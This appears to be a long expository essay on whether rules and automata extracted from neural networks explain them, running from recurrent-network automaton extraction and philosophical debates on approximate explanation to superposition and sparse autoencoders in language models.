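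*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online text on discrete-time recurrent networks, turns this idea into a formal definition. If the automaton moves from state j to state i on symbol k, the network must satisfy

gₖ(Xⱼ) ⊆ Xᵢ,

where Xⱼ and Xᵢ are the regions for the two states and gₖ is the network's update for that symbol. In words, every point in the first region has to land somewhere in the second.

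The parity network with w = 10 meets these conditions. Let "even" be the range from 0 to 0.2 and "odd" the range from 0.8 to 1. From anywhere in "even", a 0 leads to an activation of 0.047 or less and a 1 leads to 0.953 or more, so noise of up to 0.1 after each symbol can't push the activation out of the correct range. With w = 3 there are no such regions. The "even" activations lie below 0.5 and the "odd" ones above it, but both come arbitrarily close to 0.5, so any fixed amount of noise eventually mixes them up. The theorem does not apply to this network, even though it computes parity perfectly with exact arithmetic.

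An experimenter can also use the regions to test whether the first network and the automaton work by the same mechanism. If they do, moving the network's activation from 0.05 to 0.15 partway through a string should not change the answer, and moving it from 0.05 to 0.95 should reverse it. Both predictions are correct. The network therefore contains the automaton in a clear sense that does not depend on where an observer draws the cells.

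Casey justified assuming noise on the grounds that every computer makes rounding errors and only solutions that survive them are of interest. Casey derived the corollary that a noisy network with finitely many units can carry out only the computations of a finite automaton. The original proof contained an error, and Casey gave a new one in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages. Casey's result implies that such networks cannot do this for strings of every length if there is noise.

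For a robust network, the method of Giles and colleagues succeeds once the cells are fine enough. This is in tension with Omlin and Giles's preference for the smallest automaton, which always came from the coarsest cells that fitted the training data. Their other automata came from finer cells and had almost the same error rate on long strings as the networks (with 1,000 training strings, 4.41% for the automata and 4.59% for the networks). These automata may therefore have been more faithful to the networks, but Omlin and Giles did not report how often the automata and networks made the same mistakes.

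### How often training produces an automaton

Casey's theorem establishes what a robust network must look like, but not how often training produces one. Blair and Pollack investigated this in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (1995), using seven small regular languages that Tomita introduced in 1982 and that became a common test. Tomita 1, for example, consists of the strings without 0s, and Tomita 4 of those without three 0s in a row.

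Blair and Pollack avoided Kolen's first problem by letting the network's behaviour determine the regions. Their method begins with two regions, the states where the network accepts and those where it rejects. Whenever a symbol leads from one region into two different ones, the method splits that region. They proved that if the splitting stops, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never stops.

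In practice they had to approximate the state space with a grid of points, so they ran the method on a coarse grid and a fine one. An automaton that grows sharply on the finer grid suggests that the language is not regular. Their networks had only two hidden units. The table gives the number of states in the largest automaton after the network had learned its training strings and, for languages 4 and 6, again after further training.

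| Tomita language | Smallest correct automaton | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4, at first | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 4, later | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6, at first | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6, later | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Four of the seven networks came to behave like finite automata, and three of those automata had the fewest states possible for their languages. The fourth, for language 5, had seven states instead of four, which suggests that the network had learned a somewhat different language. Manolios and Fanelli (1994) observed in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* that networks can become true automata if they train for long enough, but the networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 remained non-regular even after 10,000 passes through the training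 data.

All seven networks fitted their training strings, so success on those strings shows little about whether a network contains an automaton. Tomita's training sets were small, and Blair and Pollack suggest that more comprehensive ones might have prevented the non-regular solutions. The change to an automaton can also be abrupt. After 371 passes, the network for language 4 had learned its training strings but was not regular, and the fine grid gave an automaton of up to 2,564 states. One pass later, the method returned the correct four-state automaton, although the weights had moved by a distance of only 0.004, too little for a comparison of the weights to reveal the difference.

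### Extraction by queries

Grids become useless for larger networks, since even two intervals per unit give 2^100 cells for 100 units. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead uses the network as the teacher in L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which we can answer by running the network. For parity, the empty string and "1" get different answers, so the automaton needs at least two states. The second kind of question is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, on which string it fails.

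The second kind of question is probably intractable for a network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer. They divide the network's state space roughly into regions, starting with just one, and compare the automaton this division implies with L*'s proposed automaton. When the two automata disagree on a string, the researchers run the network on it to see which is wrong. If it is the proposed automaton, they give the string to L* as a counterexample; otherwise, they split one of the regions in two.

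Every counterexample is therefore a real mistake, and every state in the final automaton exists because the network treated some actual strings differently. This meets part of Kolen's objection, because a badly chosen grid can no longer add unnecessary states. But the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network. For some networks the process would also run for a long time and produce more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues stop it at a limit and keep the latest proposal, which they found still generalised well to the network. The result mainly describes the network's outputs. Dividing the state space helps find counterexamples, but L* does not require its states to match regions inside the network.

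The method also found strings misclassified by some networks that had scored 100% on both training and test strings, which showed that these networks had not learned the intended language. Here the automaton is useful because it matches the network rather than the intended language, unlike the almost perfect automata of Omlin and Giles.

### How states merge during training

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how an automaton forms. They trained a recurrent network with 100 rectified linear units on the parity of all strings up to length 10 and extracted an automaton after every pass. They treated each string's activation vector as a state, rather than dividing the space into cells, and two strings shared a state only if their vectors coincided. Strings that share a state also satisfy Kolen's definition, because the network must respond identically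 to whatever symbols follow.

At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string, in effect memorising the data. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only finitely many remained, and the network suddenly generalised to strings of every length tested, up to 10,000. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged belonged to strings that would produce the same outputs whatever symbols followed.

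Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two strings require the same answers and one already gets them, moving the other string's vector closer to it reduces the error. In their simplified model, two vectors merge if the strings agree on the correct output after every continuation in the training data and

C < N · G^(n − m).

Here N is the number of those continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter string. G is the factor, below 1, by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. The right-hand side grows with more data and with longer strings, so very short strings may keep separate states although the task does not require it. Minimising the automaton removes these redundant states without changing any output, but it hides a distinction that the network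 still makes.

This is better evidence that a trained network contains an automaton than a high score on long strings would be, because the network's internal states merge as its behaviour improves. A two-state rule using "even" and "odd" describes the network's answers at every length tested, although nobody assigned a unit to either state. However, parity is hardly an intuitive task in Smolensky's sense.

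The result does not extend to every network or task. Van Rossem and Saxe say only that networks trained on short strings "sometimes" generalise to all lengths. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, some networks trained on inputs of at most five symbols matched the target exactly on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested, while others did so only up to six. The paper extracts compact automata either by grouping nearby hidden states or by gradually pushing graded transitions towards all-or-nothing ones. It states that its proofs of correctness apply to the extracted automata and carry over to the networks only under further conditions.

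## Does a rule set that approximates a network explain it?

A few of the automata that researchers extracted from recurrent networks matched both the networks' answers and their internal states. Most rule sets from the 1990s matched only the answers, and only on most inputs, but researchers still offered them as explanations. Critics object that such rules sometimes give different answers from the network, and that even when the answers agree, the rules may reach them differently.

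### Rudin's case against approximate explanations

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong." Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the first. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, people could use it instead of the first. If it is not completely faithful, it misdescribes the first model for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the first model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which inputs those are has little reason to trust it on any of them.

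The 90% figure is less damaging than it looks, because anyone who can run both models can see which answers don't match. This check cannot show whether the models agree for the same reason, and Rudin considers that the more important problem.

Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. In all of Rudin's data sets, these two factors correlate with race, so a rule that predicts arrest from race could imitate the model fairly well but be wrong about how it works. Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation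 with age and criminal history. Because the program is secret, this is only a possibility.

Perfect agreement with the network is also less useful than the first half of Rudin's argument suggests. Aytekin's exact decision trees could replace the network, but a tree with 2^64 branches is too large for anyone to understand.

Rudin recommends that people who make high-stakes decisions use models they can read in the first place. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and she reports that a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts arrests equally well. In Zhou's terms, this replaces a network, so it does not help someone who wants to know how an existing network works, or a psychologist who uses networks to model people. Rudin suggests calling approximations of existing models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

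### Gas laws, vampire bats and loan decisions

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends approximate explanations against what he calls the rationalisation objection. According to this objection, an approximating model probably provides no significant understanding because it computes a different function from the original model and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher grants both differences but rejects the conclusion, because many successful scientific models have the same defects.

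One of his examples is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). The law treats the molecules as if they never interacted, although they do. The van der Waals equation corrects for their size and for the attraction between them, and it shows where the simpler law is safe. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by only about 0.4%. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. A student who knows only the simpler law still understands something about why a gas pushes harder when someone compresses it.

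Fleisher takes a more extreme example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that have not. Biologists model this as a repeated game between two players, in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real populations are finite and reproduce sexually, which affects how traits spread, but ignoring these facts lets biologists see the effect of returning favours. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) uses her phrase in arguing that people can understand an opaque model through a description that is not strictly true.

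Fleisher applies this reasoning to LIME, a program that explains single decisions. Suppose a network refuses a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. If debt gets a large weight in this sum, the user infers that debt mattered in the network's decision.

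The network does not compute a weighted sum of this kind, but Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions are useful. The sum is simple enough to understand. It marks unimportant features by giving them a weight of zero, just as the ideal gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero. It also concentrates on small changes, the ones an applicant could realistically make. In one case he cites, LIME showed that a network that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. Anyone can test that explanation by showing the network a picture of a wolf on grass.

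Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone does not disqualify an explanation, but thinks the comparison between methods like LIME and the gas law is not yet justified. She judges these methods by the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory, under which an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can confirm that interactions between molecules hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature by deriving a more exact equation term by term and finding that each further term contributes less.

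Her example of a bad idealisation is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

Sullivan suggests testing an explanation of a network by removing from the input every feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network's decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that had applied this test to LIME or to SHAP, a similar program. Other researchers had managed to make both programs hide the feature that mattered most to a decision, which was a discouraging sign.

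The bat model would fail this test, because population size does make a difference. Fleisher and Sullivan therefore disagree partly about which idealisations are legitimate. But users of the bat model also need to know its limits. It shows what returning favours contributes to the evolution of sharing, and it would be a poor guide to how fast sharing spreads in a small colony. Fleisher notes that scientists understand the limits of the gas law well, and he concedes that methods like LIME often give conflicting explanations of the same decision. He claims only that an approximation can in principle explain a network.

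If an approximation counts as an explanation only when we know where it fails, some of the rule sets from earlier sections qualify. The weights of the unit with weak connections from C and D show exactly when the rule "A and B" is wrong, and Smolensky could state when the laws of physics stop describing his circuit network. Craven's elevator tree comes close, because it fails mainly at near ties. His promoter trees do not qualify, because nobody could predict on which examples they would disagree with their networks.

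### Income and postcode

A rule can also be a bad explanation even if it has no known errors. Suppose a lender's records contain only high-income applicants from the north of a city and low-income applicants from the south. A network learns from these records to approve the northerners and refuse the southerners. Four simple rules match the network on every record.

| Applicant | In the records? | "High income" | "Northern postcode" | "Both" | "Either" |
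|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high income, north | yes | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| low income, south | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| high income, south | no | approve | refuse | refuse | approve |
| low income, north | no | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |

All four rules have a fidelity of 100%, and a larger sample of records would not distinguish them. An experimenter can do so by taking a northerner with a high income and changing one of the two attributes at a time. If the network still approves when only the postcode changes, that rules out "northern postcode" and "both". If it refuses when only the income changes, that rules out "either", leaving only "high income".

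The network can fit the records without using income. If the two inputs are coded the same way, they are equal in every record, and backpropagation changes their weights by equal amounts, so a trained network may depend on both. The experimenter has to test the network itself to find out which inputs it uses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general framework for such cases. It treats an explanation as a simpler model used in place of the network to answer a chosen set of questions about it, including what would happen if something changed. If those questions cannot distinguish two incompatible explanations, both can get the same score. In the lending example, four rules tie on questions about recorded applicants, and the two altered applicants break the tie.

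Changing the inputs in this way amounts to measuring fidelity on a wider range of cases. If all four kinds of applicant count equally, the fidelity of "high income" stays at 100% and that of "northern postcode" falls to 50%. Bewley points out that researchers can measure fidelity on the inputs a system normally receives or on a selection of especially interesting ones. The right choice depends on the purpose. The postcode rule is good enough for an auditor who wants to predict the network's decisions on more applicants like those in the records, but it would mislead an applicant who wonders whether moving north would help.

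Interventions inside a network can distinguish networks that agree on every possible input, such as the two that computed "A and B" in the first section. No fidelity score can do this. Suppose two networks approve all applicants with high incomes and nobody else. The first has a single hidden unit that detects high income. The second has one unit for "high income, north" and another for "high income, south", and approves an applicant if either is active. Switching off the single detector makes the first network refuse everyone. Switching off the "high income, north" unit makes the second network refuse high-income northerners but still approve high-income southerners. The rule "high income" doesn't show that an intervention could affect one of these groups without the other.

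### Conforming to a rule and tacitly knowing it

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies drew a distinction that applies to these two networks. As Budding (2025) explains it in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, a system conforms to a rule if its inputs and outputs match the rule. It has explicit knowledge of the rule if it stores the rule as a statement and retrieves it when needed. It has tacit knowledge, which lies between the two, if it stores no such statement but a single causal structure lies behind all the cases the rule covers. The network with one income detector tacitly knows the rule "high income", whereas the network with two detectors only conforms to it, as would a network that had memorised every case separately.

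Davies's account addresses an objection that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised against the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky held that speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of several rule sets guides a speaker if all of them fit the speaker's behaviour and the speaker can state none of them. Davies replies that rule sets with the same consequences can require different common causes. Disrupting a common cause should affect every case of the relevant kind and no others, while disrupting one memorised case should affect only that case. But the criterion has to exclude trivial common causes. In both lending networks, the output unit takes part in every approval, which does not show that either network knows a rule about income.

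Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. He argued that one process can handle all inputs with the same meaning only if those inputs share a physical property that triggers it. A symbol in a conventional program has such a property, but the patterns that represent "coffee" in Smolensky's example do not share one, and Davies thought they might trigger different processes. If he was right, a network could answer every question about coffee correctly without knowing any rule about it.

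Budding considers this requirement too strict for large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. These models first turn each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that similarity can replace a shared property because it leads the model to process similar inputs in similar ways.

The recurrent networks of the previous section suggest that similarity is enough, but only if the rest of the network treats all nearby states alike, which an experimenter has to check. The parity network with w = 10 treats a whole range of activations as "odd", but in Kolen's example nearby states soon led to different outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe's network meets Davies's stricter requirement in its hidden layer, because the vectors for many equivalent strings came to coincide.

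Budding's evidence that language models have common causes comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights in one layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, only the edited sentence should have changed.

Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits failed to generalise or affected other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits in the place where Meng's tests had located the fact. A successful edit may therefore show where one can insert a new fact without showing where the model stored the old one. The result also concerns only one fact, worded in many ways. A rule such as "if a building is in a city, it is in that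 city's country" also covers buildings not encountered in training. Finding a common cause behind the model's answers about one tower does not show that the same cause is behind its answers about all buildings.

### Beliefs, symbols and caloric

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion from distributed storage in 1990. In everyday explanations, beliefs are separate causes. Anna may believe that the corner shop sells milk and that her friend works there, but go only because she wants milk. This explanation makes sense only if the first belief can cause her to go while the second plays no part.

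Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether each of sixteen statements was true, and a second network to judge the same statements and one more. They could not identify weights in either network that stored a particular statement. Every weight contributed to many answers, and the second network's weights differed from the first's throughout. If human memory works like this, they argued, it makes no sense to ask which belief caused an action, and beliefs as ordinarily understood do not exist. The argument also counts against extracted rules, since a reader of a rule set naturally assumes that one rule produced the answer and the others played no part.

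Differences in weights are weak evidence for this conclusion. McMillan and Smolensky found that very different tables of weights can do the same job, so two networks may process a statement in similar ways even if their weights differ greatly. A defender of beliefs can also identify a belief with a pattern of activation instead of a set of weights. The pattern for milk could then be active when Anna leaves the house while the pattern for her friend is inactive.

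Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that a network's activations are temporary, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep or thinking of something else. What lasts in a network is its weights, and the same weights store many facts. If researchers experimenting on language models can change what a model stores about the Eiffel Tower and leave most of its other facts as they were, stored facts have at least some of the independence that the three found missing. That independence is only partial, because the edits sometimes change other facts too.

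In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich had already made a similar argument about the symbols in psychological theories. He wrote that if Smolensky was right that descriptions in terms of concepts are only approximate, then symbolic theories are false, just as classical mechanics is false if quantum mechanics is right. He then asked whether the symbols themselves exist.

His comparison was with caloric, an elastic fluid that eighteenth-century scientists believed caused heat. The caloric theory made increasingly accurate predictions for decades, and Sadi Carnot relied on it when he formulated the second law of thermodynamics. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, later made better predictions without such a fluid, so scientists concluded that caloric does not exist.

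Stich expected the same fate for mental symbols if Smolensky turned out to be right. When a symbolic program learns what an echidna is, it adds a separate symbol that a programmer could move or delete. When a network learns this, weights change throughout the network, and typically no identifiable group of units refers to echidnas.

Stich also gave an opposite example. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus did not show that the planets Ptolemy described were unreal. Philosophers had no accepted theory of when a theory's failure shows that the things it describes do not exist, and Stich called the verdict on symbols a "judgment call".

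The kinetic theory of heat eliminated caloric but kept temperature and pressure, which it explained through the motion of molecules. It also explained why the ideal gas law works. An account of how a network works could likewise keep some terms of an approximate rule set and eliminate others. "High income" corresponds to a hidden unit in one of the lending networks but to no single hidden unit in the other, although the rule describes both equally well. Stich inferred from how weights change during training that such units or patterns would usually be missing, but an experimenter can look for them one term at a time.

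### The problem and the mechanism

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, propose that symbolic accounts and networks explain different things. They use two of the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. A computational-level account describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. An algorithmic-level account describes the representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution. In Marr's example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it.

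Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now show many of the abilities, such as producing new sentences, that Fodor and Pylyshyn took as evidence for symbols in the mind. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data, and its new sentences generally followed the rules of syntax. Such behaviour alone therefore no longer shows that a mind works by manipulating symbols.

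Yet these networks learned from human language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a symbolic account may correctly describe the problem that people and networks solve, but only approximate how they solve it. Part of their evidence is that both people and language models make mistakes when they judge whether an argument is logically valid, because their knowledge of the world interferes. In formal logic, only the argument's form matters.

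Approximate rules can therefore help explain a network's behavior. The rule "add -ed" describes most of what the past-tense network had to learn, so it helps explain why the network usually gets new regular verbs right. But explaining why it produced "membled" for "mail" requires looking at its coding and weights.

But a computational account applies to every system that solves the same problem. The rule "accept strings with an odd number of 1s" describes a parity network, a two-line program and a lookup table, so it cannot explain why one fails on long strings and another does not. In the lending example, even the problem being solved is ambiguous, because "approve people with high incomes" and "approve people from the north" fit the training records equally well.

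Griffiths and colleagues do not rule out that some networks implement symbolic systems at the algorithmic level too. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between exact implementation and the complete absence of symbols. They write that researchers need better tools for looking inside networks, and a clearer philosophical account of when one kind of system implements another, to find out where.

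## Do superposition and polysemantic units bear out the subsymbolic view?

Researchers studying trained networks keep finding units that respond to several unrelated things. Smolensky would have expected this, since his hypothesis 8b is that no single unit stands for a concept people consciously use. But the most popular explanation of such units, called superposition, fits badly with the rest of his view. If it is right, the network contains separate features with ordinary names, which share units because there are more features than units. Researchers with a good enough method could then separate the features and write rules about them. Attempts to do so have had mixed results.

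### Coarse coding, NETtalk and van Gelder's definition

Connectionists of the 1980s had reasons to want units with mixed meanings. To record where a point lies on a surface, a network could divide the surface into small cells and give each cell its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart recommended coarse coding instead, in which each unit covers a large circular zone that overlaps many others. One active unit locates the point only roughly, but the point must lie in the small area where all the active units' zones overlap. Doubling the radius of every zone makes the code about twice as accurate with the same number of units. But when the network must record several points at once and they lie close together, many different arrangements activate the same units, so coarse coding works only when the points are sparse.

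The same chapter describes a network that gets from a word's spelling to its meaning through middle units, each of which responds to an arbitrary set of words. An aspect of meaning, such as "is a tool", turns on only if every active middle unit supports it. The word "cat" therefore turns it on by mistake if each unit that responds to "cat" also responds to the name of some tool. If a word activates u units, each unit responds to w words, and a fraction p of all words have the aspect, the chance of this mistake is

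(1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1))^u.

With five active units and ten words per unit, the chance of error is about 49% if a fifth of all words have a given aspect of meaning, but about 1 in 200,000 if one word in a hundred does. Units with thoroughly mixed meanings can therefore be read almost without error as long as each aspect is rare.

In the mid-1980s, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce English text. It took seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one through 80 hidden units, whose roles were learned rather than designed. About a fifth of these units were strongly active for any one input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. The patterns across units were more orderly. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound and grouped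 the averages by similarity, vowels and consonants separated completely. Networks that started from different random weights developed very different final weights but similar groupings.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder built such overlap into the definition of a distributed code in *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991). (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, another name for connectionism.) He argued that the items in a distributed code must be superposed, which means that the same units or weights represent all of them at once. Spreading each item over many units is not enough, because each item might still have units of its own. The invented animal patterns in the first section are only partly superposed, since chimpanzees and gorillas share two units but each has one that the other lacks. The weights of the past-tense network come much closer to full superposition, because the same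 weights handle both "go" and "walk".

### Polysemantic units and superposition

*Zoom In* (2020), a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of a network that recognises objects in photographs, popularised the name "polysemantic" for mixed units. One unit in the network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The network also has a fairly clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves space. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely occur together. Van Gelder had used the word "superposition" for the way a code shares its units, and Olah and colleagues added the claim that the code contains separate features that later layers can recover.

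Nelson Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their small network receives a list x of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx, reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature in the compressed space. To recover a feature, the network computes how far h points in that direction and adds b, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. If most features are active in most examples, the network gives each of the most important ones its own dimension and drops the rest. If features are usually inactive, it stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

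With five features and two dimensions, the directions can form a regular pentagon. Neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.309. Other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. In this example, each feature is either absent or present at a strength of 1, and a reading above 0.35 counts as "present".

| Features present | Readings for features 1 to 5 | Features read as present |
|---|---|---|
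| 1 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | **2** |

A single feature gives the right answer, because its neighbours read 0.309 and stay below the threshold. Two adjacent features are also read correctly. But when features 1 and 3 are present together, each adds 0.309 to the reading of feature 2, which lies between them. The total of 0.618 produces a false reading of feature 2, and features 1 and 3 are missed. If strengths can vary, no better way of reading the code would help, because directions 1 and 3 add up to exactly 0.618 times direction 2, which is the same compressed state that feature 2 would produce on its own at that strength.

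How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, the network misreads half of all cases. If each is present 5% of the time, it misreads about 1%. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the training experiment with twice as many features as dimensions. When every feature was always present, no features shared a dimension. When each was present 70% of the time, 74% shared one, and when each was present 20% of the time, no feature had a dimension to itself.

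All this looks very much like coarse coding, but the evidence for direct influence is thin. Bal connects superposition with a mathematical result about how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space, and traces the method for undoing it to a 1990s theory of sparse codes in the visual cortex. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) points to research on word vectors and to compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements. Olah did discuss the older tradition in a 2023 note, where he treated superposition as one of two things that people had meant by "distributed representation". He recognised a kinship, but the note doesn't show that he took the idea from connectionists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) draws another parallel, with neuroscientists' earlier move from the preferences of single cells to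 codes carried by whole populations of cells.

### Packed features or approximate concepts?

Smolensky wrote a network's state as a mixture of concept patterns, and researchers who accept superposition use nearly the same equation, with feature directions in place of concept patterns. If superposition is right, there is a definite list of features, each feature keeps its direction in every context, and errors come from overlap between directions. In Smolensky's coffee example, however, the pattern for coffee changed with the context, so no single entry on a list could stand for it. He also denied that any description in terms of the task's concepts would be exact.

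A defender of superposition can describe the pattern for coffee in the coffee example as a fixed coffee direction plus further directions for "hot", "flat on top" and "touching porcelain", with only the further directions varying. Unlike Smolensky's account, this one predicts that one direction is active for every kind of coffee, and that changing it changes whatever the network does with coffee.

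Superposition also gives limitivism a limit stated in advance, which it often lacks. As features become rarer, collisions should disappear and rules about features should become exact. In the pentagon, halving the frequency of features that are already rare cuts the misreadings to about a quarter.

However, features could be separate and fixed without matching any concept that people use. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites a review that found no principled reason why a language model's features should be interpretable to humans. If they are not interpretable, a complete set of rules about features might exist and Smolensky would still be right about task concepts.

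### What sparse autoencoders recover

The main tool for unpacking features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the first network has dimensions. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write its task as

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where x is a vector of activations, x₀ is a constant, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and each f is zero or positive and gives the strength of one entry. Training rewards a close match to x and penalises the use of many entries. In a common variant called TopK, the designer fixes how many entries may be active at once. Researchers then name each entry after the texts that activate it, often with the help of another language model.

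The preference for few entries can pick out the wrong features even when the dictionary is perfect. When features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are present, the autoencoder can reproduce the state exactly with entries 1 and 3 at full strength, or with entry 2 alone at 0.618. The penalty favours entry 2, even though feature 2 is absent.

Bal tested the method on a toy network that packed 22 known features into eight dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if one of the dictionary's 128 entries pointed almost exactly along the same line. With four entries active at a time, the autoencoder recovered all 22 features. With 13 active, its error in reconstructing the activations was about 34 times smaller, but it recovered only 11% of the features. So a close reconstruction does not show that the dictionary lists the network's own features.

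Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers have to look for indirect signs, such as how much the dictionary leaves out. O'Neill and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but a dictionary with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them. Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained, which researchers call dark matter. A linear formula can predict much of this error from the activations, which suggests that the dictionary has not yet learned some directions. The rest of the error is nonlinear. The difference is important for the dispute with Smolensky, because one would expect missing directions if superposition is right and the dictionary is too small, while a large nonlinear remainder would suggest that no list of directions is complete.

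O'Neill and colleagues argue that the trouble comes mostly from using one dictionary for every subject. They trained autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 models, using only about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Their dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance in the activations than general-purpose dictionaries of the same size, and the unexplained part was smaller and more purely nonlinear. This is good evidence that much of the dark matter came from a shortage of capacity. But narrowing the domain does not remove the nonlinear part, and a dictionary trained on medical text does not describe the model's knowledge of law or cookery.

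Another sign is that entries do not stay tied to one concept. In feature splitting, an entry for one concept breaks up into several narrower ones. In absorption, a narrow entry takes over some of the cases a broader entry should cover. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for "animal" and acquires one for "lion". Since every lion is an animal, the autoencoder can build the animal direction into the "lion" entry and use one entry instead of two. The "animal" entry then does not fire for lions, so the rule "fires if there is an animal" has unwritten exceptions. David Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in autoencoders for real language models, and changing the size of the dictionary did not eliminate them. These exceptions look like the ones Smolensky predicted, but they arise because the autoencoder is trained to use few entries at once, so they do not show that the language model itself handles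 animals irregularly.

If a network has one definite list of features, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values should find the same list. Cho and colleagues tested this by pairing the features found by two such autoencoders and counting a pair as shared if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). They used three sets of training text for each model.

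| Language model | Share of entries found by both autoencoders |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52–54% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion weights | 55–58% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 39–42% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3 billion | 18–22% |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion | 9–11% |

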